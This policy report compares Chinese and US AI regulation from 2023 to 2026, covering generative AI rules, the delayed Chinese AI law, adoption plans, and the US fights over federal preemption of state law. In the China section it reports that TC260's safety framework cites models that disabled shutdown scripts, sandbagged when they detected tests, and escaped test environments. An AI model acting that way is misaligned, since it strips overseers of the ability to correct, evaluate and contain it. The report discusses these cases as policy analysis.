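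The list of signatories also changed, with the NDRC, the economic planning body, signing second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. Singer and Sheehan explain that signature order is one measure of bureaucratic influence in China, and that such rankings affect budgets and careers. The final text also gained three articles that promote the industry. One calls for "tolerant and cautious" supervision, and another encourages domestic chips and shared training data. Zhang reads the result as a compromise, reached after hard bargaining, that favored officials who wanted development over those who wanted strict control.

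The NDRC's signature is good evidence that the growth ministry had a say, but it doesn't show which clauses the ministry wanted to change. The dates are ambiguous too. The public consultation closed on 10 May, and the CAC approved a text internally on 23 May, seven weeks before publication. If that text was close to the final one, the CAC had accepted most of the changes within two weeks, perhaps because critics had convinced it that the draft was unworkable. But the CAC could also have spent the seven weeks bargaining with other ministries.

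In this period the NDRC began to institutionalize "consistency evaluations", which assess the economic effects of proposed regulations, including on business sentiment. These evaluations extend beyond AI and give officials responsible for growth a regular chance to object to other agencies' rules, which makes the growth explanation more plausible.

Both pressures in the Carnegie account, ChatGPT's fame and a weak economy, were already present when the CAC wrote its strict April 2023 draft. These pressures alone therefore did not produce a mild rule. The text softened after companies, scholars and economic officials had a chance to change it.

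### How standards put detail back

The July text left much undefined, including what counts as an "effective measure" to make training data more accurate. TC260, a national standards committee associated with the CAC, supplied the details. While the agencies were finishing the rules, it published lists of 48 planned standards, three of them on generative AI. It later drafted the *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services*, its most important document on the subject. Singer and Sheehan call the resulting standards "still highly burdensome", though clearer than the law about how a company could comply.

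Standards of this kind are formally recommendations, but they shape enforcement because a chatbot able to influence public opinion needs a security assessment before launch. CAC teams also audited models, focusing strongly on how they answer politically sensitive questions. Comparing only the draft and the final law would therefore overstate how much easier things became for Chinese developers in 2023.

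Eleven companies had approval by early September 2023, and the CAC registered 64 generative AI services that year and 238 in 2024. Singer and Sheehan suggest that regulators eased up partly because they had grown more confident that companies could control what their models produce. They also suggest that a forbidden chatbot answer about Taiwan does less political damage than a viral post, because a chatbot answers one person at a time.

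Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025) reports that the first publicly disclosed penalty came in June 2025, nearly two years after the rules took effect. The Shanghai branch of the CAC had ordered several services offline, and three companies put theirs back online without approval or adequate safeguards. Violations in the enforcement campaign included cloning a user's voice without consent and generating guides to exposing people's private information. Regulators could therefore enforce the protective duties, at least against companies that ignored a direct order.

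### The AI law that kept slipping

The 2017 plan had called for a preliminary framework of AI laws, ethical norms and policies by 2025. A few months after ChatGPT's release, the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would work towards a national AI law, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences then published a model law.

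The State Council's 2024 legislative plan still listed the draft AI law. According to *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, the government intended to submit the draft to the legislature that year, but the text was not public. In April 2024, the scholars who wanted a comprehensive law released a second version of their model law. It required licences only for activities on a fixed list and registration for the rest, so that compliance costs would not discourage the industry and slow its growth.

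On 14 May 2025 the State Council published a plan that no longer mentioned the draft. It promised to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI" instead. Observers have given different reasons:

- Singer and Sheehan attribute the delay to the push for development after 2022, during which Beijing preferred small changes to existing rules.
- MLex's *China's top legislature charts deliberate path on AI, new tech legislation* (2025), a report by a regulatory news service, describes a legislature that was cautious while industry called for growth and rivalry with the United States intensified.
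- Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, wrote in the state newspaper *Legal Daily* that the new wording did not make the law less urgent. It would allow lawmakers to coordinate a general AI law with laws on data, algorithms and particular sectors.

Zhang Linghan's reading is the most favorable to the government, and it appeared in an official newspaper, which was unlikely to print a different one. But real precedents support it. The Stamp Tax Law, for example, disappeared from some annual plans and still passed, so a law's absence from one year's plan is weak evidence about its prospects.

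The next plan, issued in May 2026, said the government would speed up comprehensive AI legislation. Yet it included no AI law among the 14 drafts due to go to the legislature or on the longer list of drafts in preparation, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). China still had no such law in November 2026, when an NDRC official again promised faster work on a basic, comprehensive one, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported.

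Postponing the AI law was a delay in the strict sense, but its effect is hard to judge because nobody outside the government knows whether the text contained demanding duties for developers or mostly subsidies and promises of support. The generative AI rules, by contrast, have a public draft that shows which requirements companies avoided.

### Zhang's case that the leniency is strategic

Zhang's explanation, which does not depend on a cycle, is that Chinese AI legislation works mainly by signaling what the state wants and helping people coordinate around it, rather than by punishing them. The legal scholar Richard McAdams calls this the "expressive power" of law. The Interim Measures repeat many existing duties without defining them. For example, they bar providers from infringing intellectual property when training models but don't define infringement. In Zhang's view, the measures offer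 the public little protection and send investors a strong signal that Beijing wants the industry to grow.

Zhang argues that strict rules would hurt the Chinese government's own projects, because it sets AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. Competition with the United States and the slump of 2023 made it even less willing to regulate. Beijing acts quickly when a harm threatens political stability, but discrimination, job losses and privacy breaches had not yet done so. Zhang concludes that leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European rivals, at the risk that regulation lags so far behind the technology that accidents or even disasters follow.

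Zhang also shows that China has softened technology rules outside AI. The 2017 first draft of its E-Commerce Law had eight data protection provisions, and most disappeared after technology companies lobbied against them. In September 2023 the CAC proposed dropping security assessments for most data transfers abroad after businesses complained. Softening after consultation seems fairly common in Chinese technology law, which supports the view that business interests weaken rules but makes the shock of ChatGPT look less important.

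Zhang describes Chinese rules as lenient, but also writes that China was the first and only country to require something like a licence before a chatbot's launch. Chinese authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, and Apple removed over a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. Both of Zhang's observations can be true if China is strict on speech and lenient on harms that don't threaten the state, such as breaches of users' privacy. The claim of leniency would be too strong if it covered all Chinese AI regulation, because the 2022 recommendation rules protected delivery workers and shoppers to the platforms' disadvantage.

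### Does the cycle hold up?

The cycle thesis fits 2023 well, but one case can't establish a cycle. The three complete eras before 2025 provide only two turning points, a tightening around 2020 and a loosening after 2022. If the direction of each turn were random, both would match the thesis one time in four. Much else changed at the same times, including the pandemic, Xi Jinping's consolidation of power and the lockdown protests. Singer and Sheehan also drew the boundaries of the eras in 2025, when they already knew which rules had been strict, and they have no separate measure of the leaders' confidence.

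Economic growth matches the policy eras only loosely. Policy was permissive from 2017 to 2019, when the economy was growing steadily at about 6.5%. Regulators stopped Ant Group's share sale in November 2020, a year of 2.3% growth, before the rebound that supposedly allowed a crackdown. The loosening continued in 2023 even though growth recovered to 5.4%. Leaders' confidence in China's technology fits the sequence better than economic strength does, since they thought China was behind in 2017, had caught up by 2020 and was behind again after ChatGPT.

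The ordinary lag between a technology and its regulation could also explain part of the sequence. Sheehan traces the recommendation rules to a 2017 party backlash against the news apps of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and dates official worry about deepfakes to between 2017 and 2019. The binding rules came three to five years later. On this account, the "Crackdown Era" was partly when regulators finished slow work on older problems, whatever leaders then thought of China's position.

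Content control doesn't follow the cycle. Even in the supposedly permissive Go-Go Era, the CAC introduced security assessments for new technologies in online news in 2017 and for services able to influence public opinion in 2018. In April 2018, Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, temporarily disappeared from Chinese app stores because of content its algorithm had recommended. The 2023 rules then reused the 2018 assessment. Antitrust and financial enforcement did rise and fall, as did the burden on companies from duties unrelated to politics.

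In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched leading American ones, and official confidence returned. But the economy stayed weak, and venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter compared with a year earlier. Confidence now favored tighter rules while the weak economy favored looser ones, which Singer and Sheehan say makes Beijing harder to predict. In March regulators adopted labeling rules for AI-generated content. They also watched DeepSeek more closely, and some of its staff reportedly had to surrender their passports. In May the State Council dropped the AI law from its plan. A government that was strict about information but patient about everything else might well have done that, but one that was simply tightening as its confidence returned would not have.

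## Which safety rules accompany China's plan to spread AI through its economy?

By 2025 Chinese leaders wanted factories, farms, hospitals and government offices to use AI every day, as well as chatbots to match America's. The State Council (2025) set out this goal in August in its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (AI Plus). The plan aims for more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. It is unclear from the document whether these percentages refer to people, companies or machines.

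### Safety in the growth plans

AI Plus has 14 numbered items. Six cover fields where the government wants more AI, such as industry, consumption and public services, and six cover what the AI industry needs, such as data, computing power and skilled people. The last two deal with regulation and safety. Item 13 starts with state investment and procurement, then turns to the law. Item 14 lists opaque models, false outputs and algorithmic bias as risks, calls for warning and emergency systems, and aims to make AI applications "compliant, transparent, and trustworthy".

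The State Council's opinions instruct ministries and local governments, so neither the growth language nor the safety language binds companies. The growth language still has more force because it comes with numbers and dates, and the State Council put the NDRC in charge of coordinating the work. On safety, the State Council asks officials to "refine" laws and "optimize" security assessments but sets no deadline. A province where 70% of businesses used AI agents in 2027 could say it had met its target even if none of the agents had been tested.

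Under AI Plus, the State Council also wants AI used for security, including policing, disaster warning and "precise identification of information" online. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a promise of more *anquan* can mean fewer accidents, more surveillance or both.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026–2030, covers AI far more extensively than the previous plan did. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter issue from Beijing-based Concordia AI, counts 30, so the two must have counted differently. The Plan includes a cautious line about exploring paths towards artificial general intelligence, but most of its AI content concerns practical use. The head of the NDRC expects AI-related industries to produce more than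 10 trillion yuan (about $1.4 trillion) a year by 2030.

The Plan also has more on safety than the previous one, which had one brief reference to AI safety technology. Several sections now include passages on registering algorithms, assessing security, monitoring risks and responding to emergencies. The only specific dangers the Plan lists are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. The planners could have been as specific about risks as they were about the technologies they wanted, which include multimodal models and swarm intelligence, though Concordia AI reasonably considers general wording sensible in a document that must last five years.

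### Three binding rules

Chinese regulators adopted labeling rules for AI-generated content in March 2025, and the rules took effect that September. AI services must put a visible label on synthetic text, images, audio and video, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute the content must check for labels. The labels help people recognize a faked video of a relative asking for money, and help the authorities trace who made a clip they object to.

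Lawmakers amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect in January 2026. A new article on AI commits the state to developing the industry, by supporting research on algorithms and building up training data and computing infrastructure, and to making AI safer, by improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and supervision. The article gives AI developers no new duties, although another part of the amendment raised the maximum fine for the most serious cybersecurity offences to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). The article's main value for AI safety is probably as a legal basis for later rules.

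The rules on human-like AI companions are the most interesting of the three because they cover a product that the growth plan promotes. In that plan, AI Plus, the State Council calls for AI to provide "emotional comfort and companionship" and to help care for children and older people. Four months later, the CAC published draft rules for services that imitate a human personality and form emotional ties with users. The draft required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, to have a person take over when a user talked about suicide, and to get a guardian's consent before offering minors emotional companionship. The rules became binding in 2026.

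The 2023 rules on generative AI narrowed the duty to prevent overreliance so that it covered only minors. The draft rules on AI companions extended it to adults again, but only for companions. In this case, the stricter rule came after a plan to spread AI, perhaps because officials expected millions of people to use companions and didn't want to be blamed for any harm.

### Catastrophic risk gets advice

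TC260, the standards committee, has published a new edition of its AI safety framework every year since 2024, releasing the third on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), research institutes and companies helped write the third edition under the CAC's guidance.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes dangers that the Five-Year Plan leaves out, including models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. Its preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself and could develop faster than people can predict or control. TC260 also wants AI to stay under human control at all times and calls for work on agreed principles for catastrophic risks.

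The framework is advisory, and companies that ignore it face no penalty. Its principles make promoting innovation the "first priority" but also describe risk prevention as the start and end point of governance, so a regulator could cite them to support almost any decision.

Industrial policy also appears in the framework's list of risks. Under supply chains, TC260 includes foreign export controls that cut off China's access to chips, which makes American trade policy an AI safety problem. The framework is harder to reconcile with industrial policy on open-source models. TC260 notes that users can remove these models' safeguards and that developers can't repair every copy, but in AI Plus the State Council encourages universities to give students course credit for open-source contributions. TC260 also criticizes closed models because outsiders can hardly audit them, so the framework isn't an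 argument against the open-source policy.

Other work on frontier risks is also voluntary. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) describes several examples. SCSP, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a US think tank concerned with technological competition with China.

- Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. Other Chinese companies later joined a domestic pledge.
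- DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but doesn't publish the results.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a risk framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025, is a network of research institutions that represents China in exchanges with foreign AI safety institutes. It can't order a company to submit a model for testing.

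The five parts of strictness make the difference between these instruments plain.

| Instrument | Legal force | Coverage | Risks addressed | Date | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling rules | Binding | AI services, platforms that spread content | Deception, untraceable content | September 2025 | CAC and other agencies |
| AI article of the Cybersecurity Law | Binding, but on the state | Government bodies | AI risks in general | January 2026 | No penalty for developers |
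| Companion rules | Binding | Human-like services with emotional ties to users | Dependence, manipulation, self-harm | 2026 | CAC and other agencies |
| Framework 3.0 | Advice | Developers, providers, users | Most risks, including loss of control | September 2026 | None |
| Company pledges | Voluntary commitment | Companies that sign | Frontier risks | Since 2024 | None |

Binding rules cover harms that many ordinary users would notice, or that affect the state's control of information. Only non-binding guidance addresses loss of control and AI-aided biological attacks. Breaking into a network is a crime whether or not the attacker uses AI, but no rule in the table requires developers to test whether their models can do it.

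Advice could quickly become binding in practice in China, as TC260's requirements for generative AI did through the security assessments before launch. The CAC could add tests for dangerous capabilities in the same way, but those tests would have to be developed first. An official from a CAC technical centre said in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CNR, that China still lacked routine professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors and the strength of models' safeguards. There would also be many models to test. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 Chinese large language models.

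### Tolerance first, intervention later

The Five-Year Plan endorses two methods of regulation that suit a government that wants to spread a technology quickly. Angela Huyue Zhang explains both in the DigiChina collection. Under one, "trigger-based regulation", officials let a new technology spread and step in quickly once a concrete risk appears. They put off sweeping laws until problems are visible, systematic and politically important. Zhang says this approach helped China's internet economy grow, and that the government has applied it to generative AI. But sudden interventions can frighten investors, as the crackdown on technology companies did.

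"Sandbox regulation" is for technologies that existing law blocks. Traffic law, for example, assumes that a car has a driver, so a fully driverless car can't be used outside the laboratory until the state acts. Regulators approve trials in a limited zone and work out rules on liability, insurance and technical standards as they learn. Robotaxis have reached more than 20 Chinese cities, Zhang says, while US authorities have permitted commercial service in six. The comparison is loose, since a trial in one district is not equivalent to a paid citywide service, but it supports Zhang's point that law can speed up a technology as well as slow it down.

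A sandbox doesn't have to weaken safety, because a trial on 50 streets can expose a fault before the cars reach 5,000. Trigger-based regulation is riskier, to a degree that depends on the harm. If a companion app makes some users dependent on it, complaints accumulate, regulators act, and most of the damage stops, but if a model helps someone release a pathogen, the first visible trigger may be an epidemic. TC260 seems aware of this. The framework allows developers room for error in sandboxes but calls for timely action on risks to the public, national security and human survival, though TC260 has no power to compel that action.

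### The comprehensive law

In its May 2026 agenda, the State Council promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law but listed no draft. Narrower laws were further along. According to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026), the council planned to submit an amendment to the Road Traffic Safety Law, was preparing a law against cybercrime, and wanted better rules on data, computing power, algorithms and supply-chain security. Concordia AI had predicted this piecemeal approach in the spring.

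Since then the government has mostly repeated its promise. Caixin reported that Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, described two tracks at a press conference on 3 November. One is a basic, comprehensive law to frame the legal system for AI. The other is a set of laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, along with safety standards covering an AI system's whole life. Scholars at Zhejiang University had published their own proposal for an AI law in October.

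The ministry that promised the law also coordinates AI Plus. As an economic planner, it probably wants the law to give investors legal certainty, which could still mean strict duties if they are clear. But it would also have a strong say in how much those duties cost companies.

### How China reacted to calls for a slowdown

In June and July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, executives at its American rival Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said that safety might require slower AI development. Chinese media reported this, but the Chinese government did not respond. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that set out a plan for a slowdown and called for tighter controls on chip exports to China. He also wanted a crackdown on Chinese "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

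The Chinese foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and the state newspaper *Global Times* called it a "Cold War script". In the *Global Times* report *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, a Carnegie Endowment article, argue that China's response to Amodei's essay was not the flat rejection it appears to be. Official criticism focused on his treatment of China and barely touched on the idea of slowing down. Beijing's silence after earlier calls for a slowdown supports this reading, although Amodei's essay may have drawn a response because it was more detailed and more prominent. Combining a slowdown with export controls gave Beijing an obvious reason for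 suspicion. If both countries slowed down while export controls also held back Chinese companies, the United States would keep its lead, and a state that expects to stay behind gains little from a pause.

Outside government, Sheehan and Zhuang found skepticism more than rejection. Some Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. Some influential people in Chinese AI policy said in private conversations that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in slowing development as one response. Because the conversations were private, nobody can check how common such views are, and Sheehan and Zhuang say the wider community does not support a slowdown.

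When President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, they agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to SCSP, but not on any slowdown. In mid-November an article in the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The article didn't call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as only the journal's opinion. Meanwhile Zhipu, which signed the Seoul commitments, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

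### More control or more safety?

SCSP explains this by arguing that China's main debate is between control and speed, while America's is between safety and speed. It cites a September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, which lists six categories of AI risk, starting with political security. Chen warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest, and recommended stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and more domestic technology. SCSP places the security ministry and the CAC on the side of control, and the NDRC and the industry ministry on the side of speed, though it acknowledges that they overlap, as when the industry ministry helped issue the labeling rules. Researchers who worry about catastrophic risk have much less power than either side. Developers worry more about their models giving a politically sensitive answer than about dangerous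 capabilities, because such an answer can put them out of business now.

The evidence only partly supports the reading that the growth plan redirects safety work towards control. It is more accurate to say that the plan left an old priority in place, since content control was already central years before AI Plus. China also had no binding rules on loss of control to redirect effort from. And Chen runs an intelligence service, so one would expect Chen's list to start with political security whatever the economic plan.

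The rival reading is that safety is becoming a higher priority alongside growth. The Five-Year Plan's new passages, TC260's annual editions and the *Qiushi* article all support it, but they only show attention to safety, which officials can give without restricting companies. The rules on AI companions are better evidence, because they bind companies and protect users from a product that the state is promoting. The CAC also wrote them while the economy was still weak, which fits poorly with Singer and Sheehan's cycle, in which Beijing loosens its rules when it needs growth.

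The second reading therefore holds for harms that mass adoption makes visible, such as fraud and dependence. Concern about catastrophic risk has grown, but legal duties to address it haven't. The growth goal may be part of the reason, given TC260's "first priority" and the official preference for tolerance. A simpler possible explanation is that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, as CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports. Officials who believe that would see little need for binding rules on loss of control even without an adoption target. No government draft on catastrophic risk has come to light that would help separate the two explanations, as the 2023 draft did for generative AI.

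## How did the US goal of AI dominance change federal and state safety rules in 2025?

For about a year, the United States required developers to tell the government about the dangerous abilities of their most powerful models, a requirement China still lacks. President Biden created it through an executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Trump's officials then tried to stop the states from regulating AI, with much less success.

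### What Biden's order required

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. According to the Federal Register (2023), it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and how they protected the training and the weights from attackers. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, such as by helping with a biological weapon or copying itself.

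Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. A cluster at that threshold, running at full capacity, would need just under 12 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the government could expect to learn about a cluster before its owner finished training a covered model on it.

Companies had to report safety test results to the government, but the rule didn't require their models to be safe. A company could report that its model had helped testers design a pathogen and still release the model the next day. Until the government wrote testing guidance, companies had to report only the tests they had chosen to run. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation in September 2024 to put the reports on a regular schedule, but hadn't finished it when Biden left office.

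The department had also set up the AI Safety Institute, which tested models and wrote guidance on reducing their risks. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to their models under voluntary agreements. The institute had no power to demand access or to block a release.

### Why Trump repealed it

Trump revoked Biden's AI order along with 77 other actions in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). His stated reasons concerned diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and inflation, not AI. Three days later he signed the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and described earlier AI policies as barriers to innovation. Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and suspend, revise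 or rescind whatever stood in the way of that goal. If they could not do so immediately, they were to grant companies every available exemption in the meantime.

Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order is weaker evidence about industrial policy than it first appears, because he cancelled 78 of Biden's actions that day and may have been acting on party loyalty alone. The 2024 Republican platform had already promised the repeal on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. The dominance goal better explains why Trump did not replace the order's reporting duty in 2025. That duty had nothing to do with diversity or climate, so he could have reissued it without the parts of the order that offended Republicans.

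### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's standards were voluntary.

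CAISI still signs voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and risks involving biosecurity and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to check foreign AI systems for backdoors, track how the United States compares with its competitors, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the core mission continuing under a new name. MacKenzie is right that the testing continued, but Carvao has a point about the purpose, since CAISI now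 has to test American companies while also serving as their main contact in government and defending them against foreign rules. The change redirected the institute towards security threats and foreign rivals but weakened no duties, because the institute had never imposed any.

### What the AI Action Plan cut and kept

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, compares the contest over AI with the space race. Its first policy section, on red tape, told federal agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funds. It also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to review past investigations and orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation.

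That last instruction led the FTC in December 2025 to set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The commission cited the Action Plan as a reason, which makes this a clear, though small, case of softening for the sake of growth.

The White House also wanted references to misinformation, diversity and climate change removed from the government's voluntary AI risk framework, and wanted agencies to buy only language models free of "top-down ideological bias". *Trump's Plan for AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, points out that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation.

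The plan also kept a good deal of safety work. The version in AGORA includes:

- a research programme on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), on keeping AI systems under control, and on making them harder to attack;
- CAISI evaluations of frontier models for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, in partnership with developers;
- plans for responding to AI failures in critical services;
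- a requirement that federally funded research institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

The DNA measure would be stricter than existing practice because the White House asked for enforcement instead of voluntary attestation, but it applies to laboratories, not AI developers. Most of the other items are research, tests and advice. LawAI, a legal research institute, welcomed the sections on interpretability, standards and evaluations.

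The White House justified much of this work on practical grounds. It argued that interpretability research would let the military use AI more, because poorly understood models are hard to use in defence. It also said that hospitals adopt AI slowly, partly because they distrust it and lack clear standards for managing its risks. This fits the argument that trust speeds adoption, but the White House relied on research and voluntary standards and created no duties for model developers.

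### The state laws at stake

After the federal duty ended, most of the binding rules were state laws. California has enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed that December, both address catastrophic risk from frontier models. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 addresses discrimination, and LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive US statute on the subject.

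| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (Colorado) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Similar | Developers and users of AI in hiring, lending, housing, health care and education |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Manage discrimination risks, assess impacts, review systems yearly, disclose |
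| Original or planned start | January 2026 | January 2027 | June 2026, after a postponement |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $20,000 |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are stricter than Biden's order in one respect, since a company can be fined for breaking its own published safety framework. Neither law requires government testing before release. SB 53, the California law, also includes industrial policy, as it starts planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

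### Congress refuses a moratorium

The first federal attempt to displace state AI laws came before the Action Plan. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years. Senate rules restrict what a budget bill can contain, so Senator Ted Cruz recast the ban as a condition on broadband money. States would have had to pause enforcement to remain eligible for additional funds, according to *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, published on the law firm Covington's Inside Privacy blog.

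The amount of money at risk was disputed. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* ties the moratorium condition to $500 million in new funding. Senator Maria Cantwell said a later version held the programme's whole $42 billion hostage, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

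Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed on a five-year compromise with exemptions, but it fell apart on the final night of voting. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the vote a loss for Silicon Valley leaders and for the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, who signed the Action Plan three weeks later.

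The Senate vote to strike the moratorium on state AI regulation exaggerates how many senators oppose preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The moratorium would have blocked state rules without putting federal ones in their place. Cruz himself voted to strike it once it was certain to fail. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* reports that Blackburn objected to blocking state laws before Congress had passed federal protections for children and privacy. She later drafted a bill that would preempt conflicting state laws.

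In November Republicans again sought support for new preemption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). House leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but left it out of the final text in December.

### The order of 11 December

Days later Trump issued his own order, printed in the Federal Register (2025). He argued that the United States is in a race with adversaries and that its companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win. He said that 50 sets of rules burden companies, especially start-ups, and that states sometimes regulate beyond their borders. He also accused states of forcing ideological bias into models, citing Colorado's law as an example.

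Under the order, the Justice Department had 30 days to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state AI laws. States with listed laws would lose some of their remaining broadband money, as far as federal law allows, and other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. The FTC was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national reporting standard that would displace state ones.

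Commerce also had to flag laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the constitutional right to free speech. Trump didn't name SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but both rely mainly on disclosure requirements, so this clause is the most likely to apply to them.

Trump's order exempted state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the state's own use of AI, but only from the bill that his advisers were to draft for Congress. The order doesn't stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law. Its exceptions don't include laws on catastrophic risk.

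### What the order achieved

The Justice Department set up its task force on 9 January 2026. Commerce and the FTC missed their 11 March deadlines. In April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that Commerce had published neither its list nor its broadband conditions, and that the FTC had issued no statement. The FCC couldn't start because its 90 days run from the list's publication. In June, the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), a free-market legal group, published a commentary by Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, who found that all of these steps were still missing.

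Two Republican members of Congress had asked Commerce to put their own states' laws on the list. Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York wrote to Lutnick in February about the Colorado act and the RAISE Act, S&P Global Market Intelligence reported.

The administration's one victory came in Colorado. On 9 April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the state's law, arguing that an AI model is a form of protected expression. On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case. It argued that the law violates the constitutional right to equal protection because the law requires companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups but permits some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a court blocked it three days later. Lawmakers then advanced a replacement. According to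 AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026), it drops the compulsory bias audits and disclosures and takes effect in January 2027. Jung expected the governor to sign it.

This victory is a poor guide to what will happen to other state laws. The state agreed to the pause, so the court didn't have to decide whether the law was constitutional. The equal protection argument also doesn't apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which contain no rules on discrimination. Jung notes that the department relied on a private company to bring the suit and would find it harder to sue alone.

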